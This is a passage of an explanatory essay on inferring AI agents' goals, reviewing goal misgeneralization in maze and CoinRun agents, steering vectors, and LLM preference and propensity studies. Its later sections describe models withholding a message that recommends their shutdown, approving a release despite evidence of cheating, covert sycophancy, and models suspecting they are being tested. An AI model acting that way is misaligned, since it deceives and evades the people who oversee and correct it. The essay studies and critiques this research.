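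For the same reason, a script isn't always an alternative to a goal. Three of the ten scripts search for the best route to a target, which in two of them is a block of a particular colour. We would expect much the same behaviour from an agent that wanted to reach the target. Jha and colleagues also found that in the simulated house, restricting the programs to a fixed set of routines made the predictions much worse. They suggest that inferring goals and beliefs may work better in such settings.

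At the junction, the script "fetch the key, then go to the gem" predicts the same route as the goal of getting the gem. The predictions differ once the gem becomes worthless, because an agent following the script would still fetch the key. We could add a check to the script for whether the gem is still worth having, but the script would then include the goal. The main experiments with ROTE changed the agents' surroundings but never what an outcome was worth to them. Jha and colleagues could test whether the people moving pink blocks were following a routine by telling them that pink blocks no longer count and seeing whether they keep moving them.

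## What did adding, moving and removing objects show about AI agents in mazes?

An experimenter can run the same AI agent through thousands of new mazes, change one object at a time, and switch off the agent's learning so that one trial doesn't affect the next. This would be impractical with a rat or a person. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used tests like these to find out what goals some trained agents had learned.

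### The moved coin

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right end of the level. An agent that wanted the coin and an agent that wanted to go right would therefore have behaved alike and earned the same reward in every training level.

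Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. If the agents had run into the first monster, we would have learned about their skills but not their goals.

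An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it by accident, so we need to know how often this happens. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared several agents in *CoinRun* with a simple program that always moves right and randomly chooses whether to jump.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the moved coin |
|---|---|
| Program that only moves right | 55.50% |
| Agent trained with the coin always at the end | 59.13% |
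| Agent trained to pursue both the coin and the right-hand end | 65.42% |
| Agent trained to pursue the coin wherever it is | 71.70% |

The trained agent's 59% is weak evidence that it often wants the coin, because it is 3.63 points above the score of the program in the first row, and the agent may only be better at avoiding monsters. When the researchers watched it, they saw it run past the coin and then jump up and down against the right-hand wall. Even the agent in the last row, which turns back for the coin, fails to get it in more than a quarter of the levels, so a low score doesn't prove that an agent is indifferent to the coin.

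The last two agents came from a proprietary method that used new levels, without any rewards, to propose two reward functions. One rewarded reaching the coin and the other reaching the right-hand end, and both fitted all 100,000 training levels. The third agent pursued the average of the two. For the fourth, a person looked at a picture typical of each function and chose the coin.

Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, how often an agent would hit the coin if it were invisible. Even the agents that had always found the coin at the end in training hit the moved coin more often than that, so it seems to have slightly affected their route.

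This comparison shows that the agents don't pursue the coin wherever it is, but not what they pursue instead. They might be trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level, and further tests favoured the first explanation. The agents might also have no goal and just follow a routine of running right and jumping over whatever is in the way.

The two parts of the system had even learned different things. The actor, which chooses the moves, had learned to move in a direction, while the critic, which estimates the value of the agent's situation, had learned to expect reward at a location.

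When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to pursue it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar result, in which agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later went for it anywhere in the level.

### Colours, shapes and spare keys

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. This shows that the agent relied more on colour than on shape. Either choice was consistent with its training, so we can call the agent's choice a mistake only if we know what the designers wanted.

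In another game, the agent had to collect keys to open chests. Each chest used up one key, and only opening a chest earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent often collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and fetching them delayed its reward.

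This agent may have come to value keys for their own sake. But it had never seen a surplus of keys, so it might instead have been following a rule that had always worked, or have falsely believed that it would need them all. A maze with keys but no chests would be a clearer test, provided the agent could tell there were no chests.

### Cheese away from the corner

In a third game, the agent is a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. When Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the top right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. As they enlarged the region in which the cheese could appear, the mouse got better at finding it in other places, but it still relied partly on location until the region was quite large.

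Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of these networks. In its training mazes, the cheese could be in any open square of the top-right 5-by-5 region. They ran the network in 10,000 new mazes and kept the 5,239 where the cheese was outside that region and the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split. They call the square where the routes split the "decision square".

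The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. This is stronger evidence of the object's influence than the 59% in CoinRun, because a mouse heading for the corner would not pass the cheese by accident. The cheese clearly affected where the mouse went, though the mouse didn't always reach it.

Three features of the maze helped to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. It was less likely to do so if the cheese was far from the top right-hand corner in a straight line, many steps from the decision square, or far from the decision square in a straight line. The table shows how well a statistical model could predict the outcome from these features.

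| Features used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always predict that the mouse reaches the cheese) | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| All except the distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| All except the number of steps | 81.9% |
| All except the straight-line distance from the decision square | 81.7% |

The straight-line distance is interesting because an agent that wants cheese soon should care about the number of steps to it, not how close it looks through a wall. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the mouse's pursuit of it. But the evidence is rather weak. The step and straight-line distances from the decision square to the cheese are closely correlated, and leaving out the straight-line distance lowers prediction accuracy by less than one percentage point. In twelve other networks with different training regions, the straight-line distance had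 no effect in three and the opposite effect in one, while the distance from the cheese to the corner mattered in all twelve.

Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) describe two mazes in a blog post also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. In one, the mouse went four squares out of its way for cheese near the top right corner, but in the other it wouldn't make a two-square detour for cheese further from that corner. If cheese were worth the same to the mouse everywhere, we would expect it to make the shorter detour more readily.

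Mini and colleagues describe the network as having several goals, including the cheese and the corner, which become active in different situations. Turner adds that a goal of only reaching the top right-hand region would not have earned full reward in training, because the mouse still had to find the cheese there. This is a good argument against the idea that the network had just learned the wrong one of two goals that fitted its training equally well. But a single reward function that gave more for cheese near the corner than for cheese elsewhere could also produce this behaviour. We would have to look inside the network to choose between these descriptions.

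### The cheese vector

The network's activity at its halfway point consists of 32,768 numbers, arranged in 128 channels that each form a rough map of the maze. Mini and colleagues recorded these numbers with the mouse at its starting square, once with cheese in the maze and once without. They call the difference the cheese vector. For example, if there were only two numbers, and they were (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without it, the cheese vector would be (1, 1).

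They then let the mouse run through the maze with the cheese in place and subtracted this vector at every step. If A stands for the network's activity, the altered activity is

A(cheese, current square) − [A(cheese, start) − A(no cheese, start)]

At the starting square, this is exactly the activity the network would have without cheese, so the mouse must act as if there were none. At other squares the terms don't cancel, so it wasn't clear in advance what the mouse would do.

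In 100 mazes, the subtraction made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. It usually continued towards the top right instead. Using random numbers of a similar size instead made its movements incoherent, so the effect didn't come from disturbing the network in general.

The subtraction may have removed the mouse's desire for cheese, or it may have just stopped the network from registering that the cheese was there. One reader of the blog post pointed out that making the same subtraction in the image the network receives would only erase the cheese from the picture. Grietzer, one of the researchers, had proposed a similar explanation. It predicts different behaviour than a weaker desire would.

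| Test | Prediction if the mouse stops seeing the cheese | Prediction if it wants cheese less | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the vector instead of subtracting it | Little change, because it already sees the cheese | It seeks cheese more often | Little change |
| Use the vector in a different maze | It works only if the cheese is in the same place | It works wherever the cheese is | It works if the cheese is within about two squares of its old place |
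| Compare with a maze that has no cheese | The same behaviour | Perhaps some remaining interest in the cheese | The same in two of the three mazes shown |

All three results favour the first explanation, though the third maze shows that it is incomplete. Subtracting the cheese vector therefore has mostly the same effect as removing the cheese. It confirms that the mouse's route depends on the cheese, but leaves us no better able to explain why than if we had taken the cheese out of the maze.

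The researchers also made a vector from mazes with and without an open path to the extreme top right. Adding it drew the mouse further into that corner, while subtracting it had no clear effect. This vector may also have changed what the mouse registered, in this case whether it could reach the corner.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini and colleagues found eleven channels whose activity was highest where the cheese was. To test whether the network used them, they replaced the channels' activity with that from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly pass the cheese's location to the rest of the network, although they seem to carry some other information too.

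The researchers could also steer the mouse toward a chosen spot by raising a single number in one of these channels, as if there were cheese there. This often worked, especially if the spot was near the mouse's usual path to the top right. Real cheese at the same spot attracted the mouse more strongly than any of these changes, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

Another reader asked why the researchers treated such a channel as part of the mouse's motivation rather than part of its belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that by motivation he meant whatever part of the network attracts the mouse to a place that normally contains cheese. By that definition, changing where the cheese appears to be changes the motivation. Grietzer added that different channels seem to encourage the mouse to seek cheese under slightly different conditions.

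The reader's description is better, given the distinction between goal and belief used so far. A mouse that runs to a place where it wrongly registers cheese has a false belief, but its goal is unchanged. The experiment still shows something about that goal, because the mouse heads for where the cheese appears to be.

### An agent with several targets

Later experiments extended this work to Heist, the game that Langosco and colleagues had adapted for their keys-and-chests task. The agent has to collect up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, and open the matching locks before it can reach a gem. The experimenters trained a smaller network on this game, then put it in a cross-shaped maze that had no locks, with a key or the gem in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it went to the blue key first in 93% of trials.

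Removing the locks tests the same thing as opening the door at the junction, and an agent that wanted only the gem should have ignored the keys. But in training, every key had come with a lock, and collecting the blue key first had always been right. As with the spare keys, the agent may have been following its usual order without noticing that the locks were gone.

The experimenters could change the agent's target by adding the same number to all the activity in one layer. Adding a certain positive number sent the agent to the green key first in 94% of trials, and adding a certain negative number sent it to the red key first in 52%. This too could be explained without a new goal. The activity in this layer normally rises each time the agent collects something, so raising it may make the network respond as if the agent already had the blue key, in which case the green key would be next. This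 doesn't explain why lowering the activity sends the agent to the red key.

The network also used the same channels for all targets, at different levels of activity. Setting the activity for one arm of the maze to zero kept the agent out of that arm, whichever object was in it. So the eleven cheese channels may reflect that the mouse had only one kind of object to find. These results come from a single small network, mostly at one point in its training, and some of the changes pushed its activity well outside the normal range.

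### A language model and a useless key

All these agents learned their goals from rewards in the game, but Arghal and colleagues told GPT-OSS-20B in words to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. In their main experiments, the model chose fewer correct moves as the grids became larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

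They then added a key to three kinds of grid. In the first, a locked door blocked the way to the goal. In the second, there was no door, so the key was useless. In the third, two paths to the goal were equally short, and a useless key lay on one of them. They also ran the model in a copy of the third grid without the key. They did about 100 runs of each kind.

| Result | Key needed | Key useless | Key on one of two paths | The same two paths, no key |
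|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 100% | 98.9% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Correct moves | 98.7% | 97.2% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Picked up the key | 100% | 17.0% | 67.3% | Not applicable |

The clearest result is in the first two columns, where the model always fetched the key when it was needed and left it alone in 83% of runs when it wasn't. So the key's value to the model was mainly instrumental, as it would be for a gem-seeker. An agent that wanted the key for its own sake would have kept fetching it even when it wasn't needed.

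The remaining 17% needs some other explanation. Arghal and colleagues report that 75% of the model's wrong moves in the second grid were towards the key, and conclude that the key distracted the model. But we would need to know how many wrong moves would go in that direction anyway. If the door at the junction is open, half of a gem-seeker's wrong first steps are towards the key, because there are two wrong paths and the key is on one of them. The researchers could have measured this by removing the key from the second grid and counting the wrong moves towards the square where it had been.

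The third grid has a similar problem. If the model had no preference between the two paths, we might expect it to pick up the key about half the time, clearly less than the observed 67.3%. But it might have favoured the path with the key for another reason, such as a tendency to move right before moving up. The researchers could have checked this by counting how often the model crossed the same square in the copy without the key, but the paper gives no such figure. The key attracted the model if that figure was 50%, but made no difference if it was 67%.

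Rotating and reflecting the grids didn't change how often the model moved correctly, but this result doesn't settle the question either, because both paths are correct.

Arghal and colleagues also compared the squares the model visited with and without the key. On average, 65.6% of the squares visited in either run were visited in both. They take this as a sign that the key changed the model's behaviour substantially. However, the model chooses its moves with some randomness, so two runs without a key would also differ, and the paper doesn't report by how much. We also can't conclude that the key made the model less successful, because the difference between success rates of 71.4% and 75.5% could easily be chance.

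If the key did attract the model, the reason may have been an association between keys and progress in games, which Arghal and colleagues suggest the model learned from its training text. The instructions they gave the model may also have contributed. These explained how keys and doors work and included a sentence, marked as important, saying that the model must pick up the key before it can open the door. A model that applied this instruction carelessly would fetch the key even when there was no door.

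The researchers could distinguish between these explanations by changing the words but not the grid. If they called the object a pebble and the model stopped going to it, the association with keys would be the likely reason it had gone there before. They could also keep the word "key" but remove the instructions about doors to see how much the instructions mattered.

### Checking the model's moves against its map

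On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the map that Arghal and colleagues decoded from its internal activity. The share ranged from 88.4% in grids with few walls to 37.4% in the densest mazes.

Part of this variation probably comes from chance. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so even a badly decoded map will often agree with the model. In the densest mazes, only one move from each square is correct, and a map that favoured one move at random would agree about a quarter of the time. The result in those mazes is only slightly higher.

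Conversely, between 61% and 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid, depending on the grid's size. Overall, slightly more of the model's moves were right on the real grid (about 87%) than on the decoded map (about 82.5%). If the decoded map accurately recorded the model's beliefs, and the model acted on them, we would expect more of its moves to be right on the decoded map.

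Arghal and colleagues think the decoding loses information because it puts the goal in a single square, while the model may represent the goal's location only roughly. On average, the decoded position was within two squares of the true one. When they allowed several possible positions for the goal and the agent, the maps accounted for more of the model's moves than the real grid did, but allowing more positions also gives each move more ways to count as right.

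The map that researchers decoded from the model's internal activity was about 75% accurate before the model reasoned and 60% accurate afterwards. Meanwhile, their accuracy in predicting the model's next move from its internal activity rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. We would expect this if the model used information about the grid to reach a decision and then kept mainly the decision.

To find out whether the model used this information, they replaced some of its activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else and a different move was correct. This changed the model's move only when they did it in every layer at once, and all 456 attempts with a single layer failed. But replacing everything the model has computed about the grid amounts to showing it a different grid, and replacing everything it has computed just before it answers amounts to giving it a different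 answer. So this success doesn't tell us much about how the model represents its goal.

Changing one number in the maze network was often enough to send the mouse somewhere else. Nobody has yet found a similarly simple change that redirects GPT-OSS-20B in these grids.

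## What has varying the situation shown about large language models?

Language models now sort email, draft messages and review security alerts, and researchers can change one part of these tasks at a time, as they can with grid puzzles. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Propensity Inference*, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute. They studied unsanctioned behaviour, in which a model acts on its own against norms or people's intentions. In one scenario, a model chooses which workplace messages a chief executive should see, and the unsanctioned act is to leave out a message that recommends shutting the model down.

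If a model leaves it out, the model may want to keep running. But the researchers built the scenario to provoke this behaviour, and the model may just be responding to that, since a sufficiently contrived scenario might provoke almost any behaviour. Researchers can separate these explanations by removing the threat and keeping everything else the same, but not by counting how often the model leaves it out.

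The researchers varied twelve features of the situation, six of which should matter to an agent that strategically pursues a goal.

| Strategic features | Other features |
|---|---|
| Whether the instructions give the model a goal | Instructions to avoid acting against people's wishes |
| Whether people's goals conflict with the model's | Instructions to act independently or to ask first |
| Whether somebody plans to replace or restrict the model | Instructions on how to reason |
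| Whether a person will check its actions | The amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether the unsanctioned act would work | The date |
| Whether its reasoning is private | The label on the section for its reasoning |

Järviniemi and colleagues admit that this division is a judgement call. They set each feature independently at random in every trial, and ran 628,653 trials with 23 models, ranging from Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The trials used 11 environments, which were variations on six basic scenarios. A language model judged that the unsanctioned act had occurred in 21% of trials. Companies have since released newer models than those tested.

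### Why the effects are in odds

To separate the effects of the features, the researchers fitted a logistic regression:

P(unsanctioned act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* − *c*₁ − *c*₂ − … − *c*₁₂))

Here *b* is a baseline for the model and environment, and each *c* is the contribution of one feature, given its value in that trial. The odds of an act are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Adding *c* to the sum multiplies the odds by exp(*c*).

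If a feature doubles the odds, a rate of 5% becomes about 9.5%, and a rate of 50% becomes about 67%. Percentage points would be misleading, because a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four points, but the first multiplies the odds by about 5.2 and the second by less than 1.2.

For an agent with two options, the soft-optimal formula also has this shape, and the sum is β times the difference in value between the options. If a language model chose in this way, each coefficient would be β times the amount by which a feature changed the value of the unsanctioned act to the model. But the regression would fit equally well if the feature distracted the model or gave it an instruction to follow. A large coefficient is therefore evidence that the feature affects behaviour, but not that it does so by changing what the act is worth to the model.

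### Stated goals and conflicts

The four features with the largest effects were stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions not to act against people's wishes, and instructions about independence. When a stated goal or a goal conflict had a large effect, it made unsanctioned behaviour more common in 92% of cases, as predicted. This percentage excludes the many cases without a large effect. GPT-5, for instance, never did anything unsanctioned in ten of the eleven environments.

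We would expect these effects from an agent that pursues the goal in its instructions. But a stated goal is also an instruction. One version tells the model to put business results above abstract principles. A model that then ignores a user's request may just be following that instruction rather than the user's.

The researchers also measured how much of the behaviour each group of features explains, using the Shapley value to divide the improvement in the regression's predictions between the two groups, as we did with the two keys. The strategic features accounted for slightly over half of the total improvement. For most of the 17 models with enough data, their share was between 30% and 70%, and it showed no clear trend as models became more capable.

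The figure of one half is hard to interpret. It depends on which features the researchers put on the list, and they say they can't tell whether it is high or low. It is also half of a limited total. In a check on a few combinations of model and environment, a larger regression that included details specific to each environment explained about half of the predictable variation on average, and the twelve features alone often explained much less.

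More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflicts, but this came largely from one scenario. A user asks an AI assistant to send an email opposing a decision about which computer chips to buy, and not sending it counts as unsanctioned. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but often asked the user to confirm first when there was one. Asking counted as unsanctioned because the decision was urgent and the user was busy, though a careful human assistant might well have done the same.

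Järviniemi and colleagues repeated the analysis without the four environments in which the unsanctioned behaviour was easiest to explain innocently. The effects of stated goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models and hardly changed for the rest. The evidence that goals drive unsanctioned behaviour is therefore weaker for the more capable models, which are the ones people worry about most.

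### Does it matter whether the act would work?

A gem-seeker stops fetching the key once it finds that the key doesn't turn. Similarly, a model that withholds an email to keep someone from learning something should stop withholding it if that person will find out anyway. Some trials tested this by putting a meeting with the recipient on the user's calendar for later that day. In others, a second person was independently checking the same material as the model, so a false report would probably be discovered.

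Changes like these had little effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models' unsanctioned behaviour depends less on its consequences than on the striking elements of the story, such as a conflict or a threat.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a similar test for a dog. The dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. If it whines just as much when its owner clearly doesn't believe it, it has probably learned that whining opens the door, and isn't trying to make its owner believe anything.

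The evidence about language models is weaker than this comparison suggests. The scenarios often described conflicts and threats over several paragraphs, while a single calendar entry might be the only sign that an act would fail. The models may have missed it, like a gem-seeker that hasn't noticed the open door. The researchers didn't measure whether the models expected the act to fail. An agent with nothing to lose may also try something that will probably fail.

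If a model acts for consequences, an act's chance of working should affect its choice most when the model has a goal that the act would serve. The regression can't show this, because it assumes that each feature has the same effect whatever the others are. The researchers ran a separate exploratory check for such combinations and found nothing significant, though combined effects are harder to detect than the effects of single features. A better test would describe the act's chance of working as prominently as the threat, and afterwards ask the model whether it thought the act would have worked.

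Some models also raised the possibility that they were in a test. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of the transcripts that the researchers checked. Goal conflicts made the Claude 4.5 models more likely to do this, at most doubling the odds. A conflict might therefore change a model's behaviour partly by making the scenario look artificial, but the data were too weak to show whether it did.

### Scenarios adjusted until something goes wrong

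The first versions of these scenarios usually produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers kept changing them until some appeared. Other studies of misbehaviour in language models have done this too, and it can make an effect appear where there is none.

Suppose a model's response depends on small details of wording, and one prompt in twenty sets off bad behaviour whether or not it mentions a threat. A researcher studying threats tries threatening prompts until one sets off the behaviour, then deletes the threat. The result is a new prompt, so the behaviour has a 95% chance of disappearing. If it does, the threat will seem to have caused it, even though deleting an irrelevant paragraph would have been just as likely to make it disappear.

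This is regression to the mean. If we pick something because it gave an extreme result, a slightly different version will usually give a less extreme one. Järviniemi and colleagues call it circular analysis when a study's search for a scenario produces the effect this way.

To reduce the problem, they tested each change to a scenario on random combinations of the twelve features and on randomly chosen models, so they weren't fitting the scenario to the version with the threat. The date and the irrelevant material worked somewhat like the paragraph about lunch, since removing or changing them shows how much behaviour varies for reasons unrelated to strategy.

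Some circularity may remain, because the combinations weren't evenly balanced. The model had a stated goal in 89% of trials, and 75% included a goal conflict. The researchers' adjustments may therefore have suited those versions better, which would exaggerate the effects of goals. But the unsanctioned act would have worked in 85% of trials, so the same bias should have exaggerated that feature's effect too, and that effect was still small.

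Järviniemi and colleagues were responding partly to Summerfield and colleagues (2025), who had criticised earlier research on scheming by AI systems as anecdotal and lacking clear hypotheses and proper controls. The new design addresses much of this criticism. The researchers registered their questions and analysis in advance, compared trials with and without each feature, and ran hundreds of thousands of trials rather than relying on a few striking transcripts.

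More trials do not make the scenarios more natural, though, and nobody knows how far the results apply to everyday use. Järviniemi and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no explicit account of what the models believed or which outcomes they aimed for.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Another way to learn about a model's preferences is to offer it a choice. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave language models descriptions of two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which they preferred. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. But these were only stated preferences, since a model's answer didn't bring about either outcome or affect what the model had to do next.

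Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made the models carry out their choices. Each model received two tasks, named one on the first line of its response and then began work on it. Economists call preferences inferred from such choices revealed preferences. The study covered 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In the first experiment, models chose between doing a task with a certain number of items and doing it with twice as many. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. At the same length of output, the models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. This difference was larger in more capable models. Its correlation with a standard index of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that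 always reasoned before answering and 0.58 among the nine that didn't reason, though the weaker correlation could be due to chance.

In the second experiment, the models chose between questions that people had asked on Quora. Wang and colleagues used another logistic model to estimate the effect of each feature of a question, and reported the effects in Elo points, the units of chess ratings. The last column of the table converts each effect into how often a model would choose a question with that feature over an otherwise identical baseline question.

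| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chosen over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| An answer carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| The question is obscene | −463 | 7% |

Wang and colleagues describe the third row as covert sycophancy, because a model can avoid displeasing people by not answering them. However, the models themselves labelled which questions had these features, and their labels often differed.

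The most popular questions were based on the models' own writing. When the researchers let the models write about anything, 84% of the 400 essays were contemplative, on subjects such as memory and silence. A language model then made up questions that might have prompted such essays. Nearly every model preferred these to all nine categories of real questions. Requests for product recommendations and ethical judgements were the least popular. The top and bottom categories were typically over 600 points apart, which means a model would choose the top one 97% of the time.

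Wang and colleagues call this a preference for leisure. But the leisure questions differed from the others in two ways: they were about contemplative subjects, and a language model had written them. The models may have preferred questions written by another model. The researchers could check this by having the same model write questions to match ordinary, useful answers.

The third experiment used tasks from nine sectors of the economy. Professional, scientific and technical work was the most preferred and real estate the least. Preferences differed more between models for these tasks than for questions.

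### The first option or the better option?

Many models also favoured an option because of where it appeared. In the jobs experiment, Llama 3.3 70B preferred whichever task came first by odds of 257 to 1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred whichever came second by about 40 to 1. The researchers put the options in random order and estimated this bias separately, so it doesn't explain the average preferences above. But when the bias is this strong, a single choice reveals very little about which task the model prefers.

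Position bias matters more for the finding that more capable models are more consistent. A model is inconsistent if it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. More capable models did this less often when choosing between questions, and the trend weakened only moderately when Wang and colleagues excluded models with a strong position bias. Without those models, the trend for jobs was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers reply that circular choices are incoherent whatever their cause. They are, but always picking the first option is not evidence of which task a model prefers.

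In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) met the same problem when they asked models to choose hotel rooms. Several smaller models kept picking the first room, and some results implied that a model preferred higher prices. With Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the researchers could estimate what features such as a harbour view were worth in money. The calculation is simple if we know how each feature affects the log odds of choosing a room:

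worth of the view = (effect of the view) / −(effect of one extra dollar)

β multiplies both effects, so it cancels out. This avoids the trouble we had at the junction in separating how much an agent wants something from how reliably it chooses.

The worth of a feature still depended on the prompt. It rose when the researchers described the user as a business traveller whose company was paying, and fell when they described a student on a tight budget. The prompt told the model to decide on the user's behalf, and a good travel agent would adjust in the same way. The figures may therefore reflect what the model thinks guests want, and be only weak evidence of any preference of its own.

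### Is a stable choice evidence of a goal?

Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean only a disposition to choose one thing over another, and they have good evidence that the models have preferences in that sense. It is harder to say whether the models choose a task for the sake of doing it.

Making the model do the task is meant to give the choice a consequence. This works with people because we already know that they want money and want to avoid dull work. With a language model, we are still trying to find out whether it minds sorting a long list.

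The models may instead have learned from human writing that people find sorting dull, and choose as a person would. Wang and colleagues point out that companies train models to do tedious work for their users, so this training is unlikely to have made models avoid it. That is a fair argument, but the earlier training on human text could still be responsible. The researchers couldn't test this because they had no versions of the models from before the later training.

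Researchers could test whether the model's choice depends on its outcome by reversing the connection between them. Suppose the model is told that naming task A means it will have to do task B. A model that wants to avoid sorting should now name the sorting task, while a model that responds to the description of the task will name the same one as before. In all three experiments, the model got the task it named, so both explanations predicted the same choices.

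Zhou and Ackerman (2026), cited by Wang and colleagues, tested whether models would do better work when offered outcomes they preferred, and found no reliable effect. By contrast, a rat that prefers sugar will press a lever to get it. If a model chooses one outcome over another but won't work harder for it, the choice is weak evidence that the outcome is a goal.

### Unwilling or unable?

Working harder helps only if the agent is capable of doing better. In one scenario in the propensity study, a model reviews records of tests taken by copies of itself. Some records contain cheating, and the model has to decide whether a planned release can go ahead. Recommending release is the unsanctioned act, and Llama 3.3 70B did it in 7,107 of 7,118 trials. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that many models often hadn't read all the records, so they may not have known there was any cheating to hide.

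Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, distinguish a model's inability to do a task from its failure to use the abilities it has. They test parts of the task separately, use the results to estimate how well the model could do on the whole task if it fully used those abilities, and compare that estimate with its actual performance.

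Suppose we ask a model to get the gem from behind a locked door. On separate tests, it finds the key 95% of the time, opens the door with it 90% of the time and finds its way to the gem 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, it should be able to get the gem about 81% of the time. If it succeeds only 50% of the time, its limited ability at the separate steps doesn't explain the shortfall. If it succeeds 81% of the time, it is doing as well as it can, even though it fails 19% of the time.

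The method has two weaknesses. A model may be good at each step but bad at combining them, which would look like a lack of effort. It may also make little effort on the separate tests, and we would then underestimate its ability and overestimate its effort.

Another approach is to use tasks so easy that ability hardly matters. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, wrote simple multiple-choice questions to measure propensities such as caution about risk. They point out that more ability always helps, whereas a propensity can be too weak or too strong. Somebody who is reckless and somebody who never takes a risk will both make bad bets. Their formula therefore gives a high chance of success only within a band:

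P(success) = *A* × σ(*a*(θ − lower limit)) × σ(*a*(upper limit − θ))

where θ is the strength of the propensity, σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)), *a* sets how sharply success falls off at the limits, and *A* scales the highest value to 1.

Changing the stakes shows how strong a model's propensity is, because it takes a stronger propensity to cause a mistake when more is at stake. Suppose a model likes red and must choose the pot with more money. Even a slight liking for red will make it choose a red pot holding $100 over a blue pot holding $101, but only a strong liking will if the blue pot holds $200. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted a model's success better from its capabilities and propensities together than from either alone.

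### Animals' drives are better known

Even if a model can do something and chooses not to, we still have to work out what it wanted. Smith and colleagues think this is harder for language models than for animals. We can usually assume that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and then infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, we are unsure of both its desires and its beliefs.

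Smith and colleagues compare the suggestion that a model wants to reduce its training error to the claim that animals want to pass on their genes. Such a claim may describe what training or evolution selects for, but an animal doesn't think about its genes when it looks for food.

Not knowing a model's drives also makes it harder to design experiments. Psychologists could put a rat off sugar because they already knew that the rat liked sugar and that nausea would make it stop liking it. Nobody knows of anything that reliably works like sugar or like nausea for a language model.

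Changing what a model believes is also less straightforward. If a researcher adds a threat to the prompt, the model may believe the threat, or it may take the prompt as an invitation to play a threatened AI in a story. In ordinary conversation, a model only produces text, so no separate action shows whether it meant what it said. Smith and colleagues suggest that models which use tools or write software could provide better evidence, because their actions can contradict their words.

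### The gap between belief and action

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to estimate a model's beliefs and preferences separately and then check its actions against both. They studied only GPT-OSS-20B, in a single 9-by-9 grid with a key and a locked door, using 200 attempts that totalled 3,194 moves.

They estimated beliefs by decoding the model's internal activity, as in the earlier grid experiments with a useless key. They estimated preferences by inverse reinforcement learning, looking for values of each situation that would explain the model's moves. The belief–action gap is then

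gap = (expected value of the best move) − (expected value of the move it made)

where both expected values are averages over the situations the model might think it is in.

Suppose the gem-seeker with two open doors believes there is a 90% chance that the gem is on the left. Going left first is worth 0.619 and going right first is worth 0.320. If it goes right, its belief–action gap is 0.299, because it has chosen the option it believes is worse. If it goes left, the gap is 0, even if the gem turns out to be on the right. Knowing for certain where the gem was would be worth a further 0.037, which Okcu and colleagues measure separately.

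The table gives the averages for GPT-OSS-20B. For the first column, the researchers made the model choose a move before it did any reasoning.

| Average loss of value | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| From not making the best move given its beliefs | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| From not knowing its exact situation | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total | 0.681 | 0.582 |

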